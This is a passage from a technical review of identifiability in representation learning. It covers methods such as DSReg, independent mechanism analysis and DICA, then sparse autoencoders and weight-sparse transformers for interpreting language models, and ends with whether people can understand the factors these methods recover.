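| Eight objects, each in its own lane | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Rendered rooms (3DShapes) | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.928 |

On the first two sets, the rotation step lost essentially nothing and matched a rotation fitted with the true factors as labels. However, these images suit the method well because each object stays in its own lane and so affects its own part of the picture, unlike the three dots of Rhodes and Lee, which could go anywhere.

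The rooms are a harder test, because the team did not design the renderer. The six factors are the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the scene's orientation. DCI disentanglement rose from 0.30 to 0.90. Two VAE baselines scored 0.32 and 0.35, but they trained on single images instead of pairs, with an untuned penalty. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, EncDiff had already reached 0.90 without a sparsity penalty, on differently sampled images of the same kind.

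As with the penalty in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, it is doubtful whether distinct footprints explain the result on these rooms. The L1 norm also depends on how *strongly* each factor affects each variable at each anchor point. The theorem does not cover this dependence, which could explain most of the result.

The simple shapes come from dSprites, a set of images that each show a single white shape on a black background. The team limited rotation to a quarter turn because a symmetrical shape looks the same at several angles. Even so, the first stage worked poorly, with an R² of about 0.53. The paper treats this as the limiting factor, but the rotation step may also have lowered the score, since DSReg reached only 0.60 against a corresponding ceiling of 0.73. One reason could be that horizontal and vertical position overlap, as with the moving dots, because the theorem's guarantee does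 not apply if their footprints are identical.

### Editing and control

The paper also tests whether separated factors are more useful than mixed ones in three simulated environments: moving between two rooms, pushing a block and sliding a puck with a robot arm. The representation is again an exact random rotation of the true state, so these tasks do not test the encoder.

In the basic editing task, an algorithm picks the learned factor that differs most between a start image and a goal image. It changes only that factor and looks up the nearest image in the data set. The edit succeeds if the intended property reaches its goal and the other properties change little. This comes close to testing one half of interpretability, predicting what changing a factor will do, although no people took part.

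In the control task, a linear model learns from 64 transitions how actions change the state. It may use only two inputs to predict each learned factor. The model ranks sequences of eight actions, and the simulator executes the best one. Lower errors are better:

| Environment | Error with mixed factors | Error after DSReg |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Pushing a block | 1.45 | 1.10 |
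| Sliding a puck | 1.24 | 0.85 |

DSReg also did better at editing, at predicting five steps ahead and at detecting physically implausible changes. With encoders trained on pixels, the gains in the model-based tasks were smaller but appeared in all ten runs. The control error fell from 0.63 to 0.52, and the R² of five-step predictions rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

These gains depend on the limit on inputs. A linear model that could use every input would predict equally well from either set of factors, because its weights could absorb the rotation. Klindt and colleagues prove a similar result for planning. If a plan's score does not depend on the orientation of the axes, as with straight-line distance to a goal, the best plan is the same in the rotated and true representations. Separated factors help a module that reads or acts on only a few of them, such as a controller that should move a cup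 without touching the knife beside it.

Results from a less restricted planner are mixed. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) compared a JEPA whose state consists of four orthogonal factors with a standard JEPA of equal size on three simulated walking and running tasks. Averaged over five training seeds, the factorised model planned better for the two-legged walker and the running cheetah, but worse for the one-legged hopper.

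## Recovering factors when every factor affects every observation

DSReg requires each factor to affect a different set of observed variables, which is impossible if every factor affects all of them. But the factors' effects may still differ in direction, size or curvature, and several methods use these differences to recover the factors without sparse dependence. Each method instead makes another assumption about the mixing function.

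### Perpendicular effects

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) assume in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular at every point. They motivate this with a party where several people talk at once and microphones record the mixture. Each speaker's position shapes that speaker's effect on the recordings, and presumably nobody chose the positions to suit one another. In a space with many dimensions, directions chosen independently at random are nearly perpendicular, and the assumption requires the columns to be exactly so. It would fail for the nearly parallel rays of sunlight in the earlier example, whose effects point almost the same way.

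The method penalises departures from this ideal with a contrast function:

C = E[ Σₖ log‖cₖ‖ − log|det J| ]

where cₖ is column k of the Jacobian J and E is an average over the factors. The first term is the log volume of a box whose sides are as long as the columns, and the second is the log volume of the slanted box that the columns actually span. The two are equal only if the columns are perpendicular. Otherwise C is positive. Two columns at an angle of 60 degrees, for example, contribute −log(sin 60°), or about 0.14. Reordering the factors or applying an invertible function to each one leaves C unchanged, so the contrast ignores exactly the ambiguities that element-wise recovery allows.

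In one of the paper's examples, the factors are a point's distance r from a centre and its angle θ, and the observed variables are its coordinates, r cos θ and r sin θ. The Jacobian is

J = [cos θ, −r sin θ; sin θ, r cos θ]

Both factors affect both coordinates, so the Jacobian has four nonzero entries. Darmois's construction needs only three, so a search for the sparsest independent factors would select it over the true factors. The columns of the true Jacobian are perpendicular, because −r cos θ sin θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0, which makes C zero. Gresele and colleagues prove that C is positive for every Darmois solution whenever at least two observed variables depend on each other.

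They also prove that if the mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles, the contrast excludes the rotated factors from Locatello and colleagues' impossibility proof, except for a few special rotations. But some false solutions remain. If r is distributed so that the two coordinates are independent Gaussians, the coordinates are also independent factors with perpendicular effects, and C is zero for both descriptions.

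To test the contrast, the team trained invertible networks on mixtures of five or seven factors, with 50 models per setting. Most models fitted the data well with or without the penalty, but those trained with it had higher mean correlation coefficients. The true mixing functions were all conformal, so the data met the assumption exactly.

### What perpendicular effects guarantee

Gresele and colleagues did not prove full identifiability. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved it for conformal functions of independent factors, with at most one Gaussian factor and mild conditions on the densities. This class is narrow when there are at least three factors and equally many observed variables, because it then contains only combinations of shifts, rotations, uniform rescalings and inversions (which swap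 near and far points around a centre).

Buchholz and colleagues proved a weaker, local result for perpendicular columns in general. If the mixing function stays fixed near the edges of the factors' range, any gradual deformation elsewhere must change the distribution of the data or make the columns no longer perpendicular. The result does not rule out false solutions that a gradual deformation of this kind cannot reach.

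Buchholz and colleagues use polar coordinates, in any number of dimensions, to construct cases where more than one set of factors fits the same data. For example, if points are spread evenly over a globe, their latitude and longitude are independent and have perpendicular effects, but the same is true of latitude and longitude measured from any other pole. Buchholz and colleagues don't regard such cases as a general obstacle, because they require perfectly symmetrical data and coordinates that break down at the edge of their range, as longitude does at the poles.

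*Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to data with more observed variables than factors and shows that it still avoids several kinds of false solution.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* goes further and proves global identifiability, even for dependent factors, provided that every combination of factor values is possible. One of the theorem's two other important assumptions is that the mixing function stays smooth and invertible up to the edge of the factors' range. This excludes the globe and the example with r and θ, where all angles give the same point when r is zero.

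The other assumption compares the true model with every rival that fits the data. If the relative orientation of their effects stays the same when the factors vary one at a time, it must also stay the same when the factors vary together. The paper defends this as part of what it means to be a separate factor. The assumption is hard to check in practice because it concerns all possible rivals as well as the true mixing function.

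The paper's simulations covered 720 models with three, six or nine factors. Penalising the contrast brought many of them close to perfect recovery, and worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. These data were also designed to satisfy the assumptions.

The team also ran an experiment on images, giving a β-VAE a more flexible noise distribution to remove the pressure towards perpendicular columns that Rolínek and colleagues had found. Average DCI disentanglement over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes. Perpendicular effects therefore seem to matter for these images, but factors that change separate sets of pixels always have perpendicular effects, so sparse dependence could instead explain the result.

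When factors affect overlapping sets of observations, one of the two assumptions can hold without the other. For example, if three microphones each add up a different pair of three signals, structural sparsity holds, but no two columns of the mixing matrix are perpendicular.

### Diverse effects

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (DICA) uses the rows of the Jacobian instead of the columns. It does not require the Jacobian to have zeros or perpendicular columns, or the factors to be independent. With two factors, each row holds one observed variable's responses to those factors, so one can plot each variable as a point with these two numbers as its coordinates.

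The paper's condition, sufficiently diverse influence (SDI), requires these points to lie inside a diamond centred on zero and to be spread out enough that a rubber band stretched around them encloses the largest ellipse that fits in the diamond. The band may touch the ellipse only where the ellipse touches the diamond. With more factors, the diamond and the ellipse become their higher-dimensional counterparts. Both shapes can change from one data point to another.

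DICA trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the data while maximising

E[ log det(JᵀJ) ], subject to Σₖ|Jⱼₖ| ≤ C for every observed variable j

Here C is a fixed limit on the total effect on any one variable, and the determinant is the squared volume spanned by the columns. If SDI holds everywhere, the best solution recovers every factor element-wise. A second theorem bounds the average error when SDI holds only at a dense enough sample of points.

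In an invented example, two biological processes both affect each of eight genes. Four genes respond to process A with strength 0.8 or −0.8 and to process B with strength 0.2 or −0.2, one gene for each combination of signs. For the other four, the strengths are swapped. The resulting points satisfy SDI. The table compares the true factors with two rotations. For the last column, the effects are rescaled so that the largest total effect on any gene is 1.

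| Factors | Nonzero effects | Sum of absolute effects | Largest total effect on one gene | Volume after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 16 | 8 | 1 | 2.72 |
| Rotated by 14 degrees | 12 | 7.76 | 1.12 | 2.19 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 16 | 9.05 | 1.13 | 2.13 |

The L1 penalty and the count of nonzero effects both favour the 14-degree rotation, which mixes the processes. DICA chooses the true factors because any mixing pushes some genes outside the diamond. The effects must then shrink to stay within the limit, which reduces the volume. If the processes are independent Gaussians, the contrast of Gresele and colleagues can't distinguish the true factors from the rotated ones, because the columns are tied in the same way as those of the two identical dots.

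In exchange, DICA assumes that each factor dominates some observed variables, raising some and lowering others. With two factors, and effects measured in units that make the diamond regular, at least one variable must respond to the first factor 2.4 times as strongly as to the second, and another must do the reverse. This is a weaker version of assuming anchor features. In the smallest case the paper allows, with twice as many observed variables as factors, every variable must be a pure anchor.

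A Jacobian with no zeros needs far more observed variables to satisfy SDI exactly: at least d·2ᵈ for d factors, which is 8 for two factors, 160 for five and 10,240 for ten. The diamond has 2ᵈ sides, and the points can enclose the ellipse only if at least d of them lie on each side. A point can lie on more than one side only if some factor has no effect on its variable, so when every factor affects every variable, each side needs its own d variables.

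If there are too few variables, DICA can lead to the wrong factors, just as sparsity can. In the timed quiz, for example, competence and caution give a larger volume than the true factors, speed and care.

### Tests against a sparsity penalty

The DICA team compared their method with an autoencoder that has an L1 penalty on its Jacobian, one that uses the contrast of Gresele and colleagues, and one with no penalty. They tuned the settings on separate data with known factors. These are the mean correlation coefficients for the most nonlinear of three kinds of simulated data, averaged over ten trials:

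| Factors | Observed variables | DICA | L1 penalty | Perpendicular columns | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

DICA does best throughout, and its lead over the L1 penalty grows with the number of factors. But these data are less dense than they seem. To make them suit SDI, the team shrank all but one factor to between 0.1% and 0.2% of its original size before mixing, for half of the observed variables. Those variables are almost anchor features, so a lack of sparsity doesn't fully explain the L1 penalty's lower scores. The L1 baseline may also be weak, because an autoencoder whose factors can take any scale can reduce the penalty just by scaling them up.

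DICA's advantage over the L1 penalty disappears when there are few observed variables. With three factors and 40 variables, DICA recovered the factors with an average R² of 0.90, allowing for nonlinear stretching, compared with 0.80 for the L1 penalty. With ten variables, DICA's average was 0.71 and the L1 penalty's was 0.75. With five, they were 0.64 and 0.78.

A more realistic test used SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity. The factors were the levels of five transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off), and the observed variables were 178 genes in 20,000 simulated cells. The team took the main connections from a database of mouse genes and added weaker ones at random. DICA's mean correlation coefficient was about 1, compared with 0.66 for the L1 penalty and 0.57 for no penalty. This test is better evidence than the first because the team did not construct the data to satisfy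 SDI. However, activating and repressing connections do provide the positive and negative effects that the method needs.

The team also trained DICA on handwritten digits and changed one learned factor at a time. One factor gradually turned a 3 into a 9, and another turned a 0 into a 6. They report that other factors had no clear meaning and that some changes distorted the digits badly. Like the earlier test on digits, this one provides little evidence about recovery, but it shows that dropping the sparsity assumption doesn't guarantee interpretable factors.

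### Effects that add up

Matthes and colleagues treat sparse dependence as one of several forms of what they call mechanistic independence, which concerns how factors act on observations and not how the factors are distributed. They define four main criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Needs zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Type D | No two factors affect the same observed variable | Yes |
| Type M | No factor's footprint contains another's | Yes |
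| Type S | Mixing the factors always adds nonzero entries to the Jacobian | Yes |
| Type Hₙ | Derivatives of order n that involve two different factors are zero | No |

Type D is the strictest and implies all the others. Type M is structural sparsity applied at each point separately. Type S implies Type M if one describes the factors in their sparsest coordinates.

The criteria also cover factors that consist of several numbers, such as all the properties of one object. A model recovers each of these factors as a block, though it may still mix the numbers within the block. It recovers single-number factors element-wise. The learned model has to meet the same criterion as the true one, and no true factor may split into smaller independent parts. The factors don't have to be statistically independent. The theorems establish local disentanglement, which is also global if the possible factor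 values form a suitably connected region.

Type H₂ is the simplest criterion that works without zeros. It says that the effects of different factors add up, so that with two factors

f(z) = a(z₁) + b(z₂)

Every observed variable can depend on both z₁ and z₂. If we rotate z₁ and z₂ by 45 degrees, the mixed second derivative with respect to the new factors is (b″ − a″)/2, up to sign. Unless a″ and b″ are equal everywhere, the new factors interact, and the criterion rules them out. The additive decoders that separated moving balls rely on this principle.

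This approach requires curvature, because in a linear model both second derivatives are zero and the rotated factors combine additively just as the true ones do. Matthes and colleagues therefore also assume that, at one or more points, neither the other factors' curvature nor any first-order effect can reproduce the curvature due to a given factor.

Additivity is a strong assumption too. In a photograph, the brightness of the light multiplies the effect of a surface's colour rather than adding to it. Type H₃ allows products such as z₁z₂, but its curvature condition involves third derivatives, which may be harder to estimate from data.

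Matthes and colleagues also consider perpendicular columns as a criterion, and explain why this is not enough without assumptions about how the factors are distributed. Even if every column also has length 1, a model can recover the factors only up to an affine transformation, which may mix them.

The alternatives to zeros depend more on how one measures the observations. If one doubles the horizontal coordinate in the example with r and θ, the columns are no longer perpendicular. Measuring a single gene on a different scale can also make SDI fail. Additivity still holds after a change of units, but not after a switch to a logarithmic scale. A zero in the Jacobian stays zero under all three changes, which is a practical reason to use sparse dependence where it is plausible, even though recovery is possible without it.

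## Sparse features and sparse connections in language models

Most of the methods discussed so far look for factors with distinctive effects on the observed variables, but research on language models has mostly looked for a sparse code. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A single position in this list rarely has a clear meaning. One explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than the list has positions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations.

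### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. The observed variables are the activations x, and researchers call the learned factors features. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features:

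fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with one entry per activation dimension. Training minimises

E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ ]

The second term penalises active features, and the factor ‖dᵢ‖ stops training from reducing the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of its features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

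The code is therefore very sparse, but the connections may be dense, with each feature affecting every activation dimension. The loss does not push the entries of dᵢ towards zero, because the penalty depends only on the length of dᵢ. Rotating the activations, along with every wᵢ and dᵢ, leaves the loss unchanged, so it does not favour features that affect few activation dimensions.

Making the code sparse rather than the connections is a reasonable choice for language models. Unlike a film or a gene, an activation dimension usually means nothing by itself, so there is little reason to want a feature to affect only a few dimensions. Sparse codes also suit text better than the image benchmarks, where penalising the code usually lowered the scores. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which few texts mention.

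### Scoring without the true factors

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't compute a mean correlation coefficient for its features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no gold standard for judging quality, and they use the training loss as a rough guide. They wrote descriptions of selected features and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well each description matched the texts that activated the feature. They also increased a feature's activity to see whether the output changed as the description suggested.

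Other researchers automate the whole interpretation of features. One language model writes an explanation from examples, and a model then uses the explanation to predict which other texts activate the feature. Accurate predictions give the explanation a high score, which shows that the feature has a usable description but doesn't establish that it is one of the true factors. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained on real language models and on networks with random weights received roughly equal scores in earlier work.

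Another test is to train the SAE twice. If the features are identifiable, two runs that fit perfectly must find the same ones, up to the stated ambiguities. If the features differ by more than that, at least one run has not recovered the true ones. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both runs could learn the same wrong features.

### When a sparse code is recoverable

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when the true factors can be recovered from the activations of a trained classifier. They assume that the factors z determine the input and that the probability of each label y is

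p(y | z) = softmax(W\*z)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The network computes m activations h(z), and a linear readout U turns them into the scores Uh(z). The last layer of a language model has this form, with the possible next tokens as labels.

Recovery depends on a capacity threshold n′, the rank of W\*. This is the number of independent directions in z that affect the labels. If m is at least n′, every optimal network has activations of the form Az + ν(z), where the readout ignores ν(z). To see why, compare two labels y and y′. If the network's probabilities are exactly right, then

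(u_y − u_y′) · h(z) = (w_y − w_y′) · z

where u and w are rows of U and W\*. The right-hand side is linear in z, so the part of h that the readout uses must be linear too. If m is below n′, the network can't match all the probabilities, and under mild conditions the best encoder is generally nonlinear.

Even above the threshold, there may be more factors than activations that the readout uses. A then can't be inverted, but it may still be possible to recover z if it is sparse. The spark of A is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If at most k factors are active at once and the spark is greater than 2k, Az determines z. If two different codes gave the same activations, their difference would combine at most 2k columns of A to give zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

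Suppose that two activation dimensions represent three concepts, bridges, tunnels and ferries, in that order:

A = [1 0 1; 0 1 1]

No two columns are multiples of each other, but the third column is the sum of the other two, so the spark is 3. The condition holds if only one concept is active at a time, and the direction of the activations then identifies the concept. It fails if two can be active, because the activations (1, 1) could come from either ferries alone or bridges and tunnels together.

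Recovery here does not depend on zeros in A, because rotating the two activation dimensions would generally make every entry nonzero without changing the spark. Zhou and Klindt also prove that if the labels depend on z only through A\*z, and A\* satisfies the spark condition, then the A that the network learns satisfies it too. The recovery uses compressed sensing, a set of methods for reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

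The theorem shows that the code is unique once A is known, but an SAE has to learn A as well. Learning A looks feasible when only one concept is active at a time, since the activations then lie along three lines, like the streaks in Thurstone's plots. When more concepts are active at once, activations also fall in the space between the lines.

The simulations show the same gap. With supervision, a sparse decoder recovered the factors almost perfectly at all three sparsity levels tested. Without supervision, dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, reached a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.86 with one active factor, and its score fell noticeably as more factors became active. A separate simulation supported the capacity threshold. With n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders fitted better than linear ones when there were fewer than eight activations, and both fitted almost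 perfectly with eight or more.

For real networks, Zhou and Klindt had to use a proxy. They gave individual neurons an automated interpretability score and tested whether neurons with higher scores had closer counterparts in other networks. The correlation was positive for all 12 directed pairs of vision models and weaker but still positive among three small language models. Between two macaques, the correlation was 0.16 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, neither statistically significant.

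These tests provide little evidence about SAEs because they use single neurons instead of learned features. They are more relevant to another of the paper's theorems, which gives conditions for each neuron to represent exactly one factor. The theory also covers only the activations that feed the final readout, whereas Templeton and colleagues used a middle layer. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap is that it is unknown whether real data have a true set of sparse factors.

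### Features that differ between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs had about 32,000 features and saw the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one by the similarity of their encoder vectors, then again by their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

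Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the others.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, although its closest match in the other run was almost unrelated. Shared features had higher scores on average, but a feature with a good explanation won't necessarily appear in another run.

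Later results are more favourable to SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones because the team compared only decoder vectors and used SAEs with about 16,000 features, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller SAEs overlap more between runs.

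Most features in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, activated less often and tended to detect fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

However, the unstable features together spanned roughly the same subspace in every run, like factors with identical footprints in DSReg. The instability may therefore partly be another case of the rotation problem.

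*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features were less stable when the SAE allowed more of them to be active per token. About 64% were stable with a limit of 64 active features, 56% with 128, and close to zero with 256. This fits the theoretical expectation that less sparse codes are harder to recover, although these limits are settings of the SAE, not the number of concepts that are truly active.

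### Why reconstruction is not enough

According to Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an SAE can reconstruct its data almost perfectly without recovering a single true feature. For a simple case, let two true features have activities a and b, neither of them negative, and let the SAE learn

f₁ = 2a + b and f₂ = a + 2b

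Both are mixtures, but the decoder can recover a as (2f₁ − f₂)/3 and b as (2f₂ − f₁)/3, so the reconstruction is perfect.

Whether training rules this out depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. When a = 1 and b = 0, Templeton and colleagues' penalty is 1 for the true features and 2.24 for the mixed ones (leaving out λ), so it favours the true features. But many newer SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 or more, this rule permits both solutions. This may help explain why Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent between runs than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

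Tang and colleagues propose fixing some learned features to known directions. This improved recovery in their experiments, but it requires outside information about what the features should be.

### Concepts spread over many features

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tests SAEs on generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most SAE features carried information about only one of these concepts, so DCI disentanglement was high. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over several features. A classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could.

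The features looked less separate when the team changed their activity. For each concept, they set the best-matching feature to five times its maximum activity and measured the change in every concept's predicted probability. Selectivity is the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on other concepts. When the concepts were weakly correlated, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of SAE and the two models. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, although each one may be small.

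A feature that responds to one concept can affect many concepts in the output, so its downstream connections aren't necessarily sparse. The sparsity penalty on the code doesn't prevent this. Interactions between features didn't cause these broad effects, since changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week around a ring, and that its representations of years, temperatures and colours also form curved shapes. Moving the activations along the ring from one day to the next changed the model's predictions smoothly.

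A ring lies in a plane, so an SAE could use the same few features as coordinates for every day, or it could use a separate feature for each part of the ring. The five kinds of SAE tested did something in between, with many overlapping features. Among the features for years, some tracked the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Each of these features is easy to describe, but none represents the year by itself.

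Curved families could also explain some of the disagreement between runs, because there are many equally good ways to divide a ring. Bhalla and colleagues suggest interpreting groups of features together. Their method uses which features tend to be active together and which tend not to be, and it recovered groups for temperature and colour without labels. It worked less reliably when features belonged to several families.

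### Penalising connections between features

Farnik and colleagues add sparse connections to the sparse code. Their Jacobian SAE is a pair of SAEs, one on the input of a layer and one on its output. The layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the two main components of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The combined function turns input features into activations, applies the MLP and turns the result into output features. With J as its Jacobian, the loss is

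input reconstruction error + output reconstruction error + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

Both SAEs use the TopK rule with k = 32, so only 32 features are active on each side for each token. With about 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian has around a billion entries per token, but at most 32² = 1,024 of them can be nonzero. A formula specific to this kind of layer computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs separately.

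On Pythia-410m, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries and only slightly worsened reconstruction. The features scored about the same on automated interpretability as those of ordinary SAEs, so sparse connections did not make individual features easier to describe. They may still make it easier to follow how one feature leads to another. Farnik and colleagues found the most strongly connected pairs generally interpretable but left studying them properly to future work.

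A Jacobian measures only the effects of small changes, as with the moving dots of Rhodes and Lee. This limitation matters less here because most of the relationships between input and output features were nearly linear. When the team reduced an input feature's activity by 1, from a typical value of 2.5, the Jacobian correctly predicted the size of the effect for 97.7% of input-output pairs.

These connections differ from those between factors and observations because both ends are learned. A psychologist can rotate the abilities but not the tests, whereas training a Jacobian SAE adjusts the features on both sides until few of them are connected. For a linear layer, sparse connections alone would be trivial, because the singular value decomposition always gives input and output directions that are connected one to one, whether or not they mean anything. The result is more informative because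 the codes must also be sparse, and because the method found much sparser connections in trained language models than in models with random weights. Neither fact proves that the features are identifiable.

### Removing most of the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) build sparsity into the language model itself. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also keep about a quarter of the activations nonzero.

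The models learned to predict Python code. To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it well. They froze all other neurons and channels at their average activity and counted the nonzero weights that remained. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

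The method of comparison partly favours sparse models, because the search removes neurons and channels, not individual weights, so the circuit in a dense model keeps nearly every weight between the neurons and channels that remain. The circuits themselves are better evidence. The one for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) copies the quote type to the end of the string.

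The team also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The team predicted that a long list would weaken the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and the model did make this mistake. Similarly capable dense models made it too. But the team chose the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work.

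Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

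A follow-up study tested individual weights instead of selected circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe the contexts in which this changed the predictions. They then restored the weight only in the contexts that fitted the description. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75% of its effect, while restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The description could apply to no more than half of the text, and it had to hold up on new text. The table covers only nonzero weights:

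| Model | Weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training data. Sparsity raised the share of weights that passed the test about sixfold, but over 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still failed. The test also requires only a description of when a weight matters, not of what it does.

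Sparse weights don't guarantee the sparse dependence that the identifiability theorems require. A weight connects two parts of a network, not a factor to an observed variable. Unlike an entry in a Jacobian, it has the same value for every input, but its effects may spread through later layers. If each neuron fed into ten others, one neuron could reach 1,000 after three layers, so a model with very sparse weights can still contain neurons that affect every output.

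## Whether people can understand the recovered factors

A model recovers the true factors if the factors it learns correspond to those that produced the data. Whether a person can interpret the learned factors also depends on that person's concepts, which may differ from the true factors. A model can therefore achieve either recovery or interpretability without the other.

### Obscure true factors and convenient false ones

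Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a ripe apple. Its appearance results from biological processes in the tree that most people know nothing about, so a model that recovered these causes would give most people variables they couldn't name. If the model learned "redness" instead, nearly everyone would understand that variable, even though it is not one of the causes.

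A method applied to gene activity could likewise recover a factor that matches a real process no biologist has described. The factor's connections would show which genes the process affects, but not what a change in the process would mean for the cell. Moran and Aragam give the more familiar example of principal component analysis, whose factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation.

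People may later come to understand factors that are obscure to them at first. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that models may contain structure people don't yet have words for, and cite evidence that chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts extracted from a model.

People can also name a mixture of factors as if it were a single factor, and this failure is easier to overlook. They need only a visible pattern to choose a label, and a mixture can have one, as the mixture of competence and caution did in the timed quiz. Being easy to name is therefore weak evidence that a recovered factor is a true one.

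Even with element-wise recovery, each learned factor can be a nonlinearly stretched version of the true one, which makes its effects harder to predict. Suppose the true factor is an object's horizontal position, from 0 to 1, and the learned factor is its fifth power. Moving a slider for the learned factor from 0 to its midpoint would move the object 87% of the way across. A user who correctly labelled the factor "horizontal position" would still mispredict how far the object moves until they had practised.

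If a learned factor is a continuous, invertible function of a true factor that varies over an interval, it at least keeps the true factor's values in order or exactly reverses them. This doesn't hold for angles, which wrap around, or for categories, which have no order.

### Whether an unstable factor can have a meaning

One argument is that factors must be identifiable before people can interpret them, because a factor that changes from one solution to the next has no fixed meaning. Joshi and colleagues argue that any label on such a factor depends on an arbitrary choice of solution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise attributes many unreliable interpretations to non-identifiability, and recommends showing all equally good explanations instead of reporting only one.

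How much it matters that training runs learn different factors depends on the purpose of the interpretation. For someone who wants to operate one trained decoder, a factor's label can be correct regardless of what other runs learn. If raising a factor brightens the picture, it will still do so after a second run has learned different factors. The sparse autoencoder features that people could describe but that did not reappear in other runs may be useful for this purpose.

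The reply is much more convincing when the aim is to learn about the viewers, genes or abilities behind the data. If another model fits equally well but implies a different explanation, the first explanation is no better supported than the second.

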